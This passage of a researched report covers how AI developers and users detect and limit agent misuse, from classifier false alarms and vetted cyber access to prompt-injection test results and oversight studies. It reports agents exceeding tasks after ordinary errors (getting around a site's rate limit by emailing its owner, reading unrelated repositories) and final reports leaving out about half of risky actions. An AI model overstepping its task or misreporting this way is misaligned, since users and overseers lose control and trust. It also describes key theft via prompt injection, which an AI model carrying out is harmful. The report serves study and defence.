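Even an accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms when misuse is rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 of 1,000,000 sessions are malicious, and that a classifier catches 95% of the malicious sessions and wrongly flags 1% of the lawful ones. It will flag 95 malicious sessions and 9,999 lawful ones. Fewer than 1% of the flagged sessions are malicious, although the classifier judges about 99% of all sessions correctly.

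Now suppose every flagged session goes through a second check that keeps 90% of the true flags and 1% of the false ones. On average, that leaves 85.5 malicious sessions and about 100 lawful ones.

| Checks used (invented numbers) | Malicious sessions flagged | Lawful sessions flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| Two independent checks | 85.5 | 100 | 46% |
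| Two checks with similar weaknesses | 85.5 | 5,000 | 1.7% |

The improvement depends on the second check being independent, meaning that it doesn't tend to make the same mistakes as the first. If both react to the word "exploit", they will often wrongly flag the same lawful sessions. The last row assumes that the second check keeps half of the false flags instead of 1%, which removes nearly all of the benefit. A person or a system that looks at the whole account is more likely to be independent than another classifier that sees the same few messages.

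The second check also raises the number of malicious sessions that go undetected from 5 to 14.5. But if a person spent five minutes reviewing each of the first classifier's flags, it would take about 840 hours per million sessions, so developers have a strong reason to automate some of the work.

These numbers also help in deciding how severe the response to a flag should be. If a single flag only moves a session to a weaker model, as happened to van de Meer, 9,999 lawful sessions get somewhat worse answers. If it leads to a ban, thousands of innocent people may lose their accounts. It therefore makes sense to apply mild measures automatically but require more evidence for a ban. Even after both checks, more than half of the flags in this example are wrong, so they are hardly reliable enough to justify a report to the police.

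The same classifier's flags are much more likely to be correct where misuse is more common. If 10,000 of the million sessions were malicious, it would flag 9,500 of them and 9,900 lawful ones, so 49% of flags would be correct after a single check. Developers can therefore use a classifier more effectively by applying stricter checks to accounts that are already suspicious based on other evidence.

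False alarms also affect some users more than others. With an average false-alarm rate of 1%, a baker might never be blocked, while a security tester, whose work resembles an attack, might be blocked several times a day.

### Verified access for security work

If a defender and an attacker both ask a model to find vulnerabilities in "my code", an example from OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), a better classifier can't tell them apart. A verified access programme tries to do so by verifying each applicant's identity and purpose in advance. The developer then relaxes some safeguards for approved applicants but continues to monitor them. This restores part of the review that OpenAI gave up in 2022.

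Anthropic describes its three tiers in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026). OpenAI has two, under the name Daybreak.

| Tier | Who can apply | Main uses |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming flaws |
| Anthropic Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | Authorised break-in tests, developing attack tools |
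| Anthropic Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids, to test them |
| OpenAI Daybreak Blue | Individuals, companies and governments | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, checking fixes |
| OpenAI Daybreak Red | Organisations | Advanced authorised tests, controlled research on flaws |

An individual who applies to Anthropic for access needs a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations must also give their legal name, address and registration number. Red Team Access also requires evidence of professional testing. A small firm without a recognised accreditation or similar proof must have been registered for at least a year, employ at least two testers with offensive security certificates, and supply a recent test report, contract or client reference. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access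 within two days and Red Team Access within two weeks, but high demand has slowed Red Team Access decisions.

Approval reduces refusals and blocks for permitted kinds of work, but the full usage policy still applies. In every tier, Anthropic forbids extortion, denial-of-service attacks (which overwhelm a system with traffic), the mass destruction of data and any request with a stated malicious intent. OpenAI relaxes refusals only on certain models. Daybreak Blue covers GPT-6 Sol, for example, but GPT-6.2 Astra requires Daybreak Red. OpenAI also leaves the relaxed setting off until the customer turns it on, so it doesn't affect work that doesn't need it.

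Members give up some privacy in return. Anthropic requires data retention to monitor for misuse, unless an organisation is already exempt from retention on its Fable or Mythos models. By default, it also requires that automated flags be open to human review. Anthropic initially excluded most customers of Amazon's Bedrock service from the programme because Bedrock did not support such reviews. It plans to let eligible organisations keep the data in cloud storage they control, which would reduce the data's exposure without reducing the monitoring.

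### What security researchers object to

Security researchers' most immediate complaint is that the safeguards obstruct legitimate work. OODA Loop's *How AI guardrails are impeding the work of offensive cybersecurity researchers* reports that limits meant for malicious hackers also hinder network defenders and researchers who study attacks. The developers accept part of this criticism. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, it sent some risky requests to Opus 4.8 instead. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that Dianne Penn, a product manager at Anthropic, said the company was being deliberately conservative and that this might affect some legitimate security work. Anthropic still warns approved users to expect some mistaken blocks.

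Verification also favours established organisations. Independent researchers can get Anthropic's Defense Access or OpenAI's Daybreak Blue, but they can't apply for either company's more permissive tiers. This disadvantages people who work alone and need to write a working attack to prove that a flaw is serious. Testing firms that join Anthropic's programme still need separate approval for each service they provide to clients.

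Axios calls the two developers "kingmakers". Access to models has become a competitive advantage in cybersecurity, so a developer's decision about one firm can help or hurt its rivals. The decisions also involve politics. Anthropic is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers, and considers whether a government could force an applicant to share its access. It reviews every application for Specialized Access with the US government. A power company in another country may therefore need approval from an American company, working with the US government, to test its own grid with the least restricted models.

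Looser rules would also carry risks, and good credentials don't prove good intentions. One ShinyHunters affiliate claimed to have collected bug bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies they had broken into and extorted. Earning bounties would normally count as evidence of honest work. Governments also press developers to be strict. According to OODA Loop, the US government imposed export restrictions on Mythos and Fable in June, at least partly because of a report that users could bypass their safeguards.

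The programmes seem to help defenders. Project Glasswing, Anthropic's earlier scheme for vetted organisations, had verified at least 129,000 software flaws by October, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). The total doesn't show how many were serious, or how many the same teams would have found with a publicly available model. It therefore supports giving defenders access, but isn't enough to decide how strict the entry requirements should be.

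### Why Anthropic paused new releases

On 30 November 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) described several steps that Anthropic had taken to slow down. One was to pause the general release of new frontier models, its most advanced ones, until it could improve its misuse classifiers. Amodei wrote that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

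This release pause is separate from another delay described in the same essay. Anthropic also postponed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (how reliably the model follows its users' intentions and human values). *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Amodei called the training delay proactive and said no incident had prompted it. Anthropic paused the release, by contrast, because it had examined its classifiers and found them inadequate for the models it was about to sell.

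The statement is good evidence that Anthropic doesn't expect that training a model to refuse harmful requests will be enough. It also suggests that a model's abilities can improve faster than the checks around it. A classifier error rate that is acceptable for a model that can do little harm may be too high for a stronger one, because each malicious session the classifier misses could do more damage.

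But Amodei gave no error rates in the statement and did not say which kinds of misuse were the problem. The classifiers may have missed too many malicious requests, or caught enough of them only by blocking too much lawful work. The standard is also Anthropic's own, so outsiders can't tell from the statement how far the classifiers fell short or whether another company's classifiers would have met it.

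Amodei was comparing the classifiers on Anthropic's existing products with the safeguards more capable models would need, so the announcement doesn't show that those classifiers had failed. The pause applies to general release, so Anthropic could still give the new models to vetted customers first, as it did with Mythos.

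## Which misuse does enforcement miss?

Enforcement misses some misuse however good the classifier is, because a classifier can only check activity that passes through the developer's own service, and a ban only helps if it applies to the person responsible.

### Stolen keys

A company that builds on a developer's models identifies itself with an API key, a long string of characters that its software sends with every request. The developer charges the key's owner for any activity under that key and attributes it to them. If a thief copied the box wholesaler's key, anything the thief did with it would look like the wholesaler's activity.

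The French-speaking activist who pursued 42 organisations in spring 2026 ran the campaign for a month entirely on stolen keys, according to Anthropic, which tracks the activist as GTG-50029. The activist collected keys that companies had accidentally exposed in public and switched between them, so the attacks were mixed in with the owners' normal traffic. ShinyHunters affiliates also stole keys from their victims and used one for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

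Someone who steals an API key can run an agent under the owner's name and sell the key afterwards. The owner is billed for the use and may be banned for it. If the developer suspends the key, the thief has to find another, but the owner's business stops too, and the developer may still not know who the thief was. Owners can make theft harder by storing keys safely, but the developer can't do that for them.

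A stolen key may also give the thief its owner's privileges. If the owner has passed the checks for a verified access programme, the thief might get the programme's relaxed safeguards without passing any checks. Anthropic has seen groups try to reach restricted models through AI vendors, evaluators and trusted access programmes.

GTG-50020, a Russian-speaking criminal who had previously broken into hotel booking and payment platforms, used prompt injection to extract several developers' keys from one AI company's automated testing system. The attacker then used those keys to keep attacking the same company and others, and tried similar methods on about thirty AI companies in about four days. GTG-50020 was trying to reach an unreleased Claude model but never did. Anthropic stresses that the attacker took the keys from its customers and did not get into Anthropic's own systems.

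A developer can sometimes spot a stolen key from a change in behaviour, such as when a wholesaler's account that has only ever compared box prices starts probing government mail servers. The change is harder to see when the key belongs to a software company with thousands of users, because its traffic is already varied. To notice the change, the developer needs a record of normal use, and some customers pay for a service that keeps no such record.

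### Resellers

People who can't get an account, or don't want to give their name, can buy access from a reseller. The developer then sees a single customer, even if hundreds of people are using the account. Anthropic found that some people running influence operations had reached Claude through third-party services that hid their location. Fraudulent resellers increasingly use stolen API keys and replace each one when its allowance runs out.

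GTG-50021, a Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group, cheated its buyers as well. It advertised cheap access to Claude but secretly sent their requests to a different model. Its software also stole the buyers' Anthropic logins, which the group sold to other resellers. A buyer who only wanted a discount could therefore appear responsible for an attack that someone else ran through their account.

Business terms from OpenAI (2023) already barred customers from reselling or leasing access to their accounts. Since 20 November 2026, OpenAI has also required prior review and approval for any service that lets third parties use its models directly. A company doesn't need approval just to use a model in its own app's features. The wholesaler's ordering agent is therefore exempt, but a site that sells access to many developers' models through one login needs approval. The rule is less clear for some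 other products, such as a writing app whose chat box passes almost anything to the model.

The rule restores part of the advance review that OpenAI dropped in 2022, for the customers whose own users OpenAI knows least about. The policy doesn't specify what OpenAI will check, but it would be sensible to ask whether the service knows who its users are and can cut one off. Criminal resellers won't apply, but OpenAI can now close an unapproved service without first showing that one of its users did harm. Such a rule does little about a seller like GTG-50021, which wasn't supplying the model it advertised.

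### Projects spread over several companies

Even when account holders are who they appear to be, a developer sees only what they send to its own models. Suppose a scammer plans a campaign with one company's model, has a second company's model build the website and uses a third company's model to talk with victims. Each part could look harmless to a careful reviewer, because the first company sees a marketing plan, the second sees an online shop and the third sees something like role-play.

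This case is invented, but several real ones had the same structure. The surveillance platform in Mali used Claude for engineering and other models for the dossiers, and GTG-50029 had agents vet findings from several models.

Developers also lose sight of what their product generates once it leaves their service. Anthropic acknowledges that it can't see an influence operation once it is live, while a social network usually sees one only when the posts are circulating. Outside information can fill this gap. Anthropic first identified the pro-Russian radio operation in the Central African Republic after a tip from the investigative project All Eyes on Wagner. Developers can also warn each other, but only after one of them becomes suspicious.

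### What developers keep, and for how long

How much of a business customer's API activity investigators can look back at depends on the company and the model.

| Service | Prompts and answers kept |
|---|---|
| OpenAI API, standard terms | Up to 30 days, to detect abuse |
| OpenAI API, zero data retention | None, with narrow exceptions |
| Anthropic API, most models | None by default |
| Anthropic API, Fable and Mythos models | At least 30 days |
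| Anthropic API, content flagged by automated systems | Up to 2 years |

These general rules come from OpenAI's API documentation and Anthropic's *API and data retention*, but some features have their own rules. Neither company offers zero data retention for agents that run on its own servers. Anthropic keeps these agents' transcripts until the customer deletes them. A customer who wants to leave fewer records therefore has a reason to run the agent's software elsewhere and get only the model from the developer.

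Some enforcement continues under zero data retention. Classifiers still check requests as they arrive, and Anthropic keeps their results and may keep flagged content. Content that wasn't flagged at the time is lost. This seriously hinders anyone investigating a project split into innocent-looking parts, because those parts are the evidence.

Anthropic began requiring 30-day data retention for its strongest models in June 2026. According to its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (2026), espionage and extortion campaigns become visible only across many requests, as do attempts to get past a model's refusals by trying hundreds of slightly different prompts. Some known cases still lasted longer than 30 days, and GTG-50029's month of activity would barely fit within that period.

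Many banks and other regulated firms found the requirement hard to accept because they have their own confidentiality duties. Both companies have responded with systems that look for patterns over time without showing the content to the developer's staff, though the two systems alert different parties.

Under the system described in Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, the customer can store the records in its own cloud account. Anthropic's software analyses them and sends any flags to the customer, whose staff investigate. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that the customer then has to find people to handle the flags. This arrangement works well for stolen keys, because the rightful owner can best judge whether the activity is theirs. It works much less well when the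 customer or its security team is responsible for the misuse, because the flags go to the people they are about.

*Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that OpenAI's version also gives the customer the full alert, but OpenAI receives the category and severity. This lets OpenAI act against a dishonest customer. If the customer says the alarm was false, though, OpenAI would have little evidence to check that claim unless the customer shared the content. In severe cases, OpenAI can require a customer to let OpenAI staff read flagged material as a condition of access to particular models. It must first notify the customer in writing, which gives a guilty customer time to stop or move elsewhere.

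While Anthropic phases in its system, the company's *Covered Models* offers eligible customers temporary use of the Fable models with zero retention, for their own internal business. This exempts some customers from retention, a safeguard that Anthropic introduced as necessary for these models. Large regulated firms are probably among the customers least likely to plan an attack, but someone could still steal their keys.

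### Models that nobody can switch off

All these gaps concern models on a developer's servers, where the developer can at least close an account. OpenClaw is free software for running an agent on one's own computer. If the agent sends its requests to Claude or GPT, the model's developer can still refuse them, but if it uses an open-weight model on the owner's hardware, no developer can see or stop the activity. People also share modified copies of open-weight models that no longer refuse harmful requests.

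The strongest open models are hard to run because of their size. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026). Even at half a byte each, these need 1.4 terabytes of memory, far more than an ordinary computer has. Many users therefore rely on a company that hosts the model for them, which could monitor them and close their accounts. K3's licence requires some companies that sell access to the model to make a separate agreement with Moonshot, but TechInformed reports that this condition doesn't apply to internal use. A criminal group that rents servers and installs the model itself doesn't go through a company that hosts the model, and the servers' owner may not know what is running on them.

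A developer can't supervise an open model after release, so it has to build in any protection beforehand. Moonshot tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, announced on 23 October 2026, by removing material related to cyberattacks from the training data. It published results for versions with and without the cuts. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the scores on Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws.

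| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

Training had raised the model's score 57.2 points above K3's, and the cuts removed 9.5 of those points, about a sixth. The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but the released model is still far better at this work than K3, which had already completed a simulated attack on a network.

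One likely reason is that exploiting a flaw relies heavily on ordinary programming skills, such as reading unfamiliar code and working out why it fails. A developer can't remove those skills without ruining the model's ability to program. K3.1 Pro is a further-trained version of K3, as Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* explains, so it probably kept much of K3's knowledge. An agent with a browser can also look up some of what its training left out. Filtering should work better against harms that depend on rare facts than against those that depend on general skill. It does nothing about fraud, harassment or fake reviews, which require no hacking knowledge.

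Still, Moonshot only wanted to avoid extending what freely available models can do. By its own figures it succeeded, since the released version does not beat DeepSeek's model, as the full version would have. The benefit lasts only as long as other developers show the same restraint, because an attacker can download the strongest model available. Anyone with enough computing power and suitable data can also train the missing skills back into the released version.

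### For and against open release

The main argument against releasing strong models openly is that nobody can undo the release. If a developer finds criminals abusing a hosted model, it can add a classifier or withdraw the model, but it can't recall downloaded copies. The Decoder reports that Britain's AI Security Institute warned of "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse" from the growing hacking abilities of open models. The institute estimated that open models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones, compared with six to ten months at the start of 2025. On that estimate, an ability that Anthropic or OpenAI now reserves for vetted customers could be free to download within the year. Defenders have until then to find and fix the flaws that such a model would exploit.

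Supporters of open release can point to many lawful uses. The coding company Cursor used Kimi to help build its agent Composer 2, and the delivery company DoorDash gives lower-level work to another Kimi model, according to Fortune (2026). A hospital or law firm can run an open model without sending confidential files to anyone. A security researcher wrongly blocked by a developer can keep working, and a power company abroad can test its grid without asking an American firm. Open release also helps research. Access to the models' internal parameters let Sun and colleagues investigate why phone agents carried out tasks that the agents recognised as harmful.

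Supporters of open models can also argue that criminals get access to closed models anyway. GTG-50029 and ShinyHunters both used Claude, partly through other people's keys. This argument has some force, but the evidence is one-sided because Anthropic can report only on misuse of its own models, and a hacker who ran an open model privately would not appear in any threat report.

An open model weaker than those already available adds little for an attacker and may be useful to everyone else. A release that sets a new high in hacking ability deserves the most caution. The developer could first offer such a model through its own servers, watch how people misuse it, and only then decide whether to publish the parameters. Moonshot left less than two weeks between announcing K3.1 Pro and its deadline for publishing the parameters, which is hardly long enough to learn much.

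### Can websites act as a second check?

An agent has to interact with other people's websites to do most kinds of harm, whatever model it runs on. A site that can recognise agents can therefore sometimes stop misuse that no developer can see.

Software that requests a web page normally includes a name for itself, called the user agent. Anyone can write any name there, but signed requests are harder to fake. The company that operates the AI agent creates a pair of cryptographic keys, publishes one and keeps the other secret. It uses the secret key to compute a signature for each request, and the website checks the signature against the published key. An impostor who copies the company's name can't produce a valid signature without the secret key.

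A site can use the signature on an agent's requests to identify the operator and complain to it, even though the signature doesn't show who set the task. For example, a review site that receives 300 suspicious reviews in signed requests can send the details to the operator, which may be able to find the account responsible. The operator knows its customers but couldn't easily have linked one to the harm without the site's report.

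Companies differ in how openly their software identifies itself. In *Fetch, Read, Reuse*, Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026) tested the tools that fetch web pages for AI search. They set up their own websites, asked questions about the pages through each company's API between September and November, and recorded every request the sites received.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name given | ChatGPT-User | Claude-User | An ordinary browser |
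| Typical requests per question | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Read the site's crawling rules | No | Yes | No |

A site sets its crawling rules in a file called robots.txt, which lists what automated visitors may read. Anthropic's tool had requested this file in the hour before 99.9% of its page fetches. OpenAI argues that the rules may not apply when a person has asked for the page, and xAI's documentation doesn't cover the question. The test sites allowed everything, so the study doesn't show whether Anthropic's tool would have obeyed a ban.

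xAI's requests were also hard to recognise by their origin. They came from more than a thousand networks, and only 38 of 100 that the researchers checked by hand came from hosting companies. When a site answered that a page was forbidden or missing, xAI's tool sent between 4 and 14 requests for it, while the other two sent one.

Even a site that recognises these tools can detect only part of what people do with them. All three companies reused a page fetched for one user to answer questions from others. If a stalker asked about a page that somebody else had recently asked about, the site might receive no request. However, Chen and colleagues studied tools that only read pages, and an agent that logs in and posts has to contact the site.

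Websites don't always let in agents that identify themselves. For *Get In, Decide, Prove*, de Valois-Franklin, Bogdan and colleagues (2026) sent two automated visitors to 555 merchant sites in September 2026. One was a simple program and the other a full browser, and both gave their name and operator. Neither could read the home page at 105 of the sites, or 18.9%. The share was 8% for sports and venue sites, 29% for retail sites and 43% for travel sites, although the survey included only 35 travel sites.

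The researchers took the merchants from the published client lists of two payment companies, so the figures may not hold for online shops in general. The visitors also had an unfamiliar name, so the same sites may treat ChatGPT's agent differently. But counting only home pages may understate the problem. When the researchers examined four large merchants more closely, three refused the declared visitors on the pages with offers.

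Blocking agents by name puts properly labelled ones at a disadvantage. Someone misusing an agent can run it in an ordinary browser, where it looks much like a person, while the bakery owner's labelled agent can't find out what a hotel room costs. If this continues, operators will have a reason to stop labelling their agents, and sites will lose the information they need to trace abuse. Courts are still working out when a site may keep an agent out.

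*Towards an Agent-First Web* (Bandara, Gore and colleagues, 2026) proposes that an agent should have the same access as the person it works for. Sites would limit how fast the agent could act instead of blocking it, and each request would include the agent's identity, the person it represents and its purpose. The stated purpose would be no more reliable than what users already tell the model, and naming the person would end anonymous browsing for everyone who uses an agent.

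Sites can prevent more misuse by checking what visitors do than by asking whether they are human or AI. A limit on new accounts, a delay before a first review appears or a call to confirm an unusually large order works the same way against a person, a hosted agent and an open-weight model on a private server. These checks can also fail. GTG-50020 used automated tools to create accounts on exchanges and marketplaces, and got past their identity checks.

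## What are users told to watch for, and does watching work?

A website's operator can see what an agent does on the site but not what its user asked for. The user knows what they asked for, so OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all ask users to supervise their agents. The companies' advice is mostly for honest users, who need protection from the agent's mistakes and from prompt injection.

### The advice and what it guards against

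The table combines advice from OpenAI's help page for ChatGPT agent, Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork safely* and *Use Claude in Chrome safely*, and Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse*. The pages overlap heavily, but not every company gives all of the advice.

| Advice | Against the agent's mistakes | Against planted instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Connect only the accounts and folders the task needs | The agent can damage less | An attacker can reach less |
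| Give specific instructions | The agent has to guess less | A planted request is less likely to pass for part of the job |
| Keep to trusted sites | Little effect | The agent reads fewer hostile pages |
| Watch the agent on email, banking and medical sites | The user may stop a wrong action | The user may see the agent leave its task |
| Read requests for approval before agreeing | The user may spot a wrong amount or recipient | The user may spot an action they never asked for |
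| Stop the task and report odd behaviour | Limits the damage | Also alerts the developer to a new attack |

According to Anthropic, limiting access helps because a prompt injection can do harm only if the agent reads something from an untrusted source and can also take an action that hurts the user. Removing either condition makes an attack much harder. Suppose the bakery owner has an agent compare box prices in a separate browser profile that isn't logged in to her email or bank. A hostile page could still mislead the agent about prices, but it could not make the agent forward her customers' messages. This protects her even if she never looks at the screen. OpenAI's *Using Ask ChatGPT sidebar and ChatGPT agent on Atlas* describes a similar logged-out mode for the agent in the Atlas browser.

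OpenAI warns against vague prompts such as "Check my email and handle everything." An agent given that instruction would have little reason to treat an emailed request for the owner's customer list as outside its job.

Some of the advice rules out tasks that people might well buy an agent to do. Anthropic strongly advises against using Claude in Chrome to manage financial accounts, legal documents, health information or work accounts with sensitive company data. It also tells Cowork users not to schedule tasks that send messages or make purchases, because nobody can watch those tasks in real time. Under this advice, the bakery owner should not let an agent reorder boxes by itself whenever stock runs low.

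### How confirmations and watch mode work

A confirmation comes just before an action takes effect. In an example from OpenAI, a user asked Operator to delete all emails under one label. The agent opened the label and selected the messages, then told the user it was about to delete them and asked whether to proceed. The user could then check the selection and agree, correct it or refuse.

The agent has to recognise which actions need the user's approval, and OpenAI trained its models to do so. According to 9to5Google, Google's agent in Chrome asks before opening certain sensitive sites, signing in with a saved password, or taking consequential actions such as payments. Ordinary software checks for sensitive sites against a fixed list, so a hostile page can't persuade the agent to skip this step. For consequential actions, Google promises only that the agent will try to pause.

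For some risky steps, the user's approval is not enough. Google's agent may ask the user to take over to complete a payment, accept terms of service or create an account. Taking over probably makes users more attentive than a request for approval would, because they have to look at the page to finish the step. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* forbids the agent from making purchases or permanently deleting messages, even with the user's permission.

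ChatGPT agent's watch mode covered the time between confirmations. It switched on when the agent used its visual browser on a sensitive site, such as a logged-in email account, and stayed on for the rest of the task. If the user became inactive or left the conversation, the agent paused until they returned. The software could not detect whether a user who stayed active was reading.

OpenAI also listed watch mode as a safeguard against users who ask for harmful tasks. It can't stop someone who is willing to watch a harmful task to the end, but having to stay at the screen would make it harder for one person to run fifty such tasks at once.

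### How often the safeguards work

In its July 2025 tests of ChatGPT agent, OpenAI found that the agent asked for confirmation before 91% of the actions that required it. The company called this an underestimate because many apparent failures were errors in the test. Among critical actions, the rate was 99.9% for high-stakes messages and 100% for payments and changes to permissions.

An agent that asks for confirmation 91% of the time will, on average, take 4.5 out of 50 independent actions that need approval without asking (50 × 0.09). The chance that it asks all 50 times is under 1% (0.91⁵⁰ ≈ 0.009). At 99.9%, the average falls to 0.05, or one missed confirmation in every twenty such jobs. Many of the unconfirmed actions would be harmless, since the agent is usually doing what the user wants.

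Confirmations also prevent harm only if the user rejects mistaken actions. OpenAI estimated that confirmations reduced the risk from Operator's mistakes by about 90%. Operator asked for confirmation in 92% of the cases where it should have, so OpenAI seems to have assumed that users catch nearly every mistake they are asked about.

Resistance to prompt injection varied more. The agent resisted 67% of attacks that required it to fetch private data, 78% of attempts to extract private data already in the conversation through the visual browser, and 99.5% of artificial examples in its text browser.

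Newer agents resist attacks much better in Anthropic's tests. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* reports how often attacks written by professional testers succeeded once the model had read them. The "probes" in the table look for planted instructions in what the agent reads, and the classifier compares each action with the user's request before the agent carries it out.

| Model | Extra safeguards | Attacks that succeeded |
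|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | None | 17.6% |
| Opus 4.5 | Best available in November 2025 | 16.7% |
| Opus 5 | None | 3.8% |
| Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 | Current probes and classifier | 0% |
| Fable 5 | Current probes and classifier | 0.3% |

The 2025 probes barely helped Opus 4.5. Much of the improvement since then is in the models themselves, which Anthropic trains on a growing library of attacks. The company replaced its previous test because none of its attacks succeeded against the newest models, so the zeros in this table may rise when testers write harder attacks.

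Anthropic also paid an outside company, Trajectory Labs, to test agents from both developers. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the testers tried 72 scenarios ten times each. No attack succeeded against Claude models with automated checks on. Against GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, 5.83% succeeded with OpenAI's automated review and 19.03% without it. The test left out the safeguards in each company's own browser products, and OpenAI has since changed its reviewer. Because the test used only 72 scenarios, the true success rate against Claude models with checks on could be as high as about 4% on new scenarios of the same kind.

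We can't directly compare these results with OpenAI's 2025 results because the attacks were different. Still, today's leading agents seem to need the user's help against hostile pages much less often than Opus 4.5 did.

### Do people notice when something is wrong?

People often miss an agent's mistakes, even when checking is their job. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to complete six short programming tasks with an agent. In two tasks the agent wrote correct code, in two it made an error that caused a visible test failure, and in two it made an error that the tests did not detect. The researchers had told participants that the tests covered only basic functions.

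Participants fixed the hidden error in 28 of 71 tasks (39%). In 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed it (79%), they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they found the error and 5.8 minutes on those where they didn't.

Beginners fixed about 17% of the hidden errors and advanced programmers fixed 57%, although the groups had only six and seven people. People who said they had more experience with agents did no better than the others.

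A visible failure made people more careful, but apparently not for long. Participants fixed a hidden error in 12 of 24 cases when it came immediately after a task with a visible failure, but in only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second group is too small for a precise estimate. But if the effect is real, users of an agent that is nearly always right will seldom see the failures that keep people alert.

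The study tested only ordinary programming errors. To test harmful actions, Anthropic had 1,053 paid professional testers use its coding agent in a practice environment. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

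Testers may have been less careful because nothing of theirs was at risk. Anthropic, which was justifying a move away from manual approval, also had an interest in the result. But low stakes alone don't easily explain the fall within sessions, since the stakes stayed the same throughout.

Anthropic calls it approval fatigue when people stop paying close attention to what they approve. In real use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests, but that alone doesn't prove they aren't reading them, because most requests are for safe, routine commands. Other behaviour suggests that many people find the requests tiresome. About a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission requests turned off, and 62% of users have turned them off at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer.

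Users also supervise differently as they gain experience. According to Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion*, which summarises an Anthropic study, the share of Claude Code sessions in which people approve every action automatically rises from about 20% among new users to more than 40% among experienced ones. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) also found that new users interrupt the agent in 5% of turns and experienced users in about 9%. Experienced users seem to let the agent work and step in when they see a problem. This may be a better use of their attention, but the study did not measure how many harmful actions people missed.

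*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, 2026), a Microsoft study based on interviews with 17 developers, describes a similar range of methods. Developers set limits in advance, planned the work with the agent, watched it run and reviewed the results. They also took shortcuts, such as treating passed tests as proof that the code was correct. This shortcut would miss the hidden errors in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues.

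### When an ordinary error leads to harm

Users are told to look for signs of an attack, such as an agent suddenly changing the subject or visiting unexpected sites. *Agent Meltdowns* (Jha, Triedman and colleagues, May 2026) showed that agents can also take unsafe steps without an attack, when the only problem is a missing file or a broken link.

The researchers ran agents in isolated test environments that produced seven kinds of everyday error. Four were on the computer, such as a missing file or one the agent had no permission to open. Three were on the web: a page that did not exist, a page missing the requested details, and a site that refused further requests after receiving too many. They tested five agent systems with models from OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic, and used a language model to look for 13 kinds of unsafe behaviour in the records.

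In 1,297 of 2,000 runs with an error (65%), the agent took, attempted or planned at least one action that the researchers rated medium or high risk. In 406 successful runs without an error, they found one medium-risk action and no high-risk ones. Giving a model more time to think did not reduce the problem.

In one run, a user asked an agent only for an analysis of some data. A site's rate limit kept blocking the agent from downloading a data file. The agent tried several ways around the limit, found the site owner's CV through another service, and used the email address on it to ask the owner for the file.

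An agent can make an honest user look dangerous by something it does on its own. In an early trial, an agent failed to find a text file on a researcher's website, so it searched the researcher's public code repositories and read every text file in them. One contained questions from an AI safety test, including requests for help with a bioweapon. OpenAI flagged and blocked the account, and the matter eventually reached the university's administration and campus security.

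The 65% figure applies only to runs in which something went wrong, so it isn't a rate for everyday use. It also depends on which errors the researchers chose. More than half of the main GPT-5 runs involved a missing web page, and the coding agents had full access to files and commands. The classification is somewhat uncertain too. When a second language model checked 150 of the runs with unsafe behaviour, the two models agreed 82% of the time on whether any unsafe behaviour had occurred.

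The agents' final reports omitted about half of all medium- and high-risk behaviour, including 41% of the unsafe actions they had successfully carried out, which may be the more worrying result for users. *SEAM* (2026) found something similar when the evidence of harm was visible only on the screen. Agents reached the page with the decisive fact, went ahead anyway and mostly didn't mention it to the user.

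Anthropic advises Cowork users to watch for whether the agent is using files or websites they didn't mention, or doing more than they asked, rather than try to check every command. Both would have been useful warning signs in many of the runs that Jha and colleagues studied. But users have to look at the agent's activity to see them, and someone who reads only the final summary may not know that anything happened.

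### Automated approval

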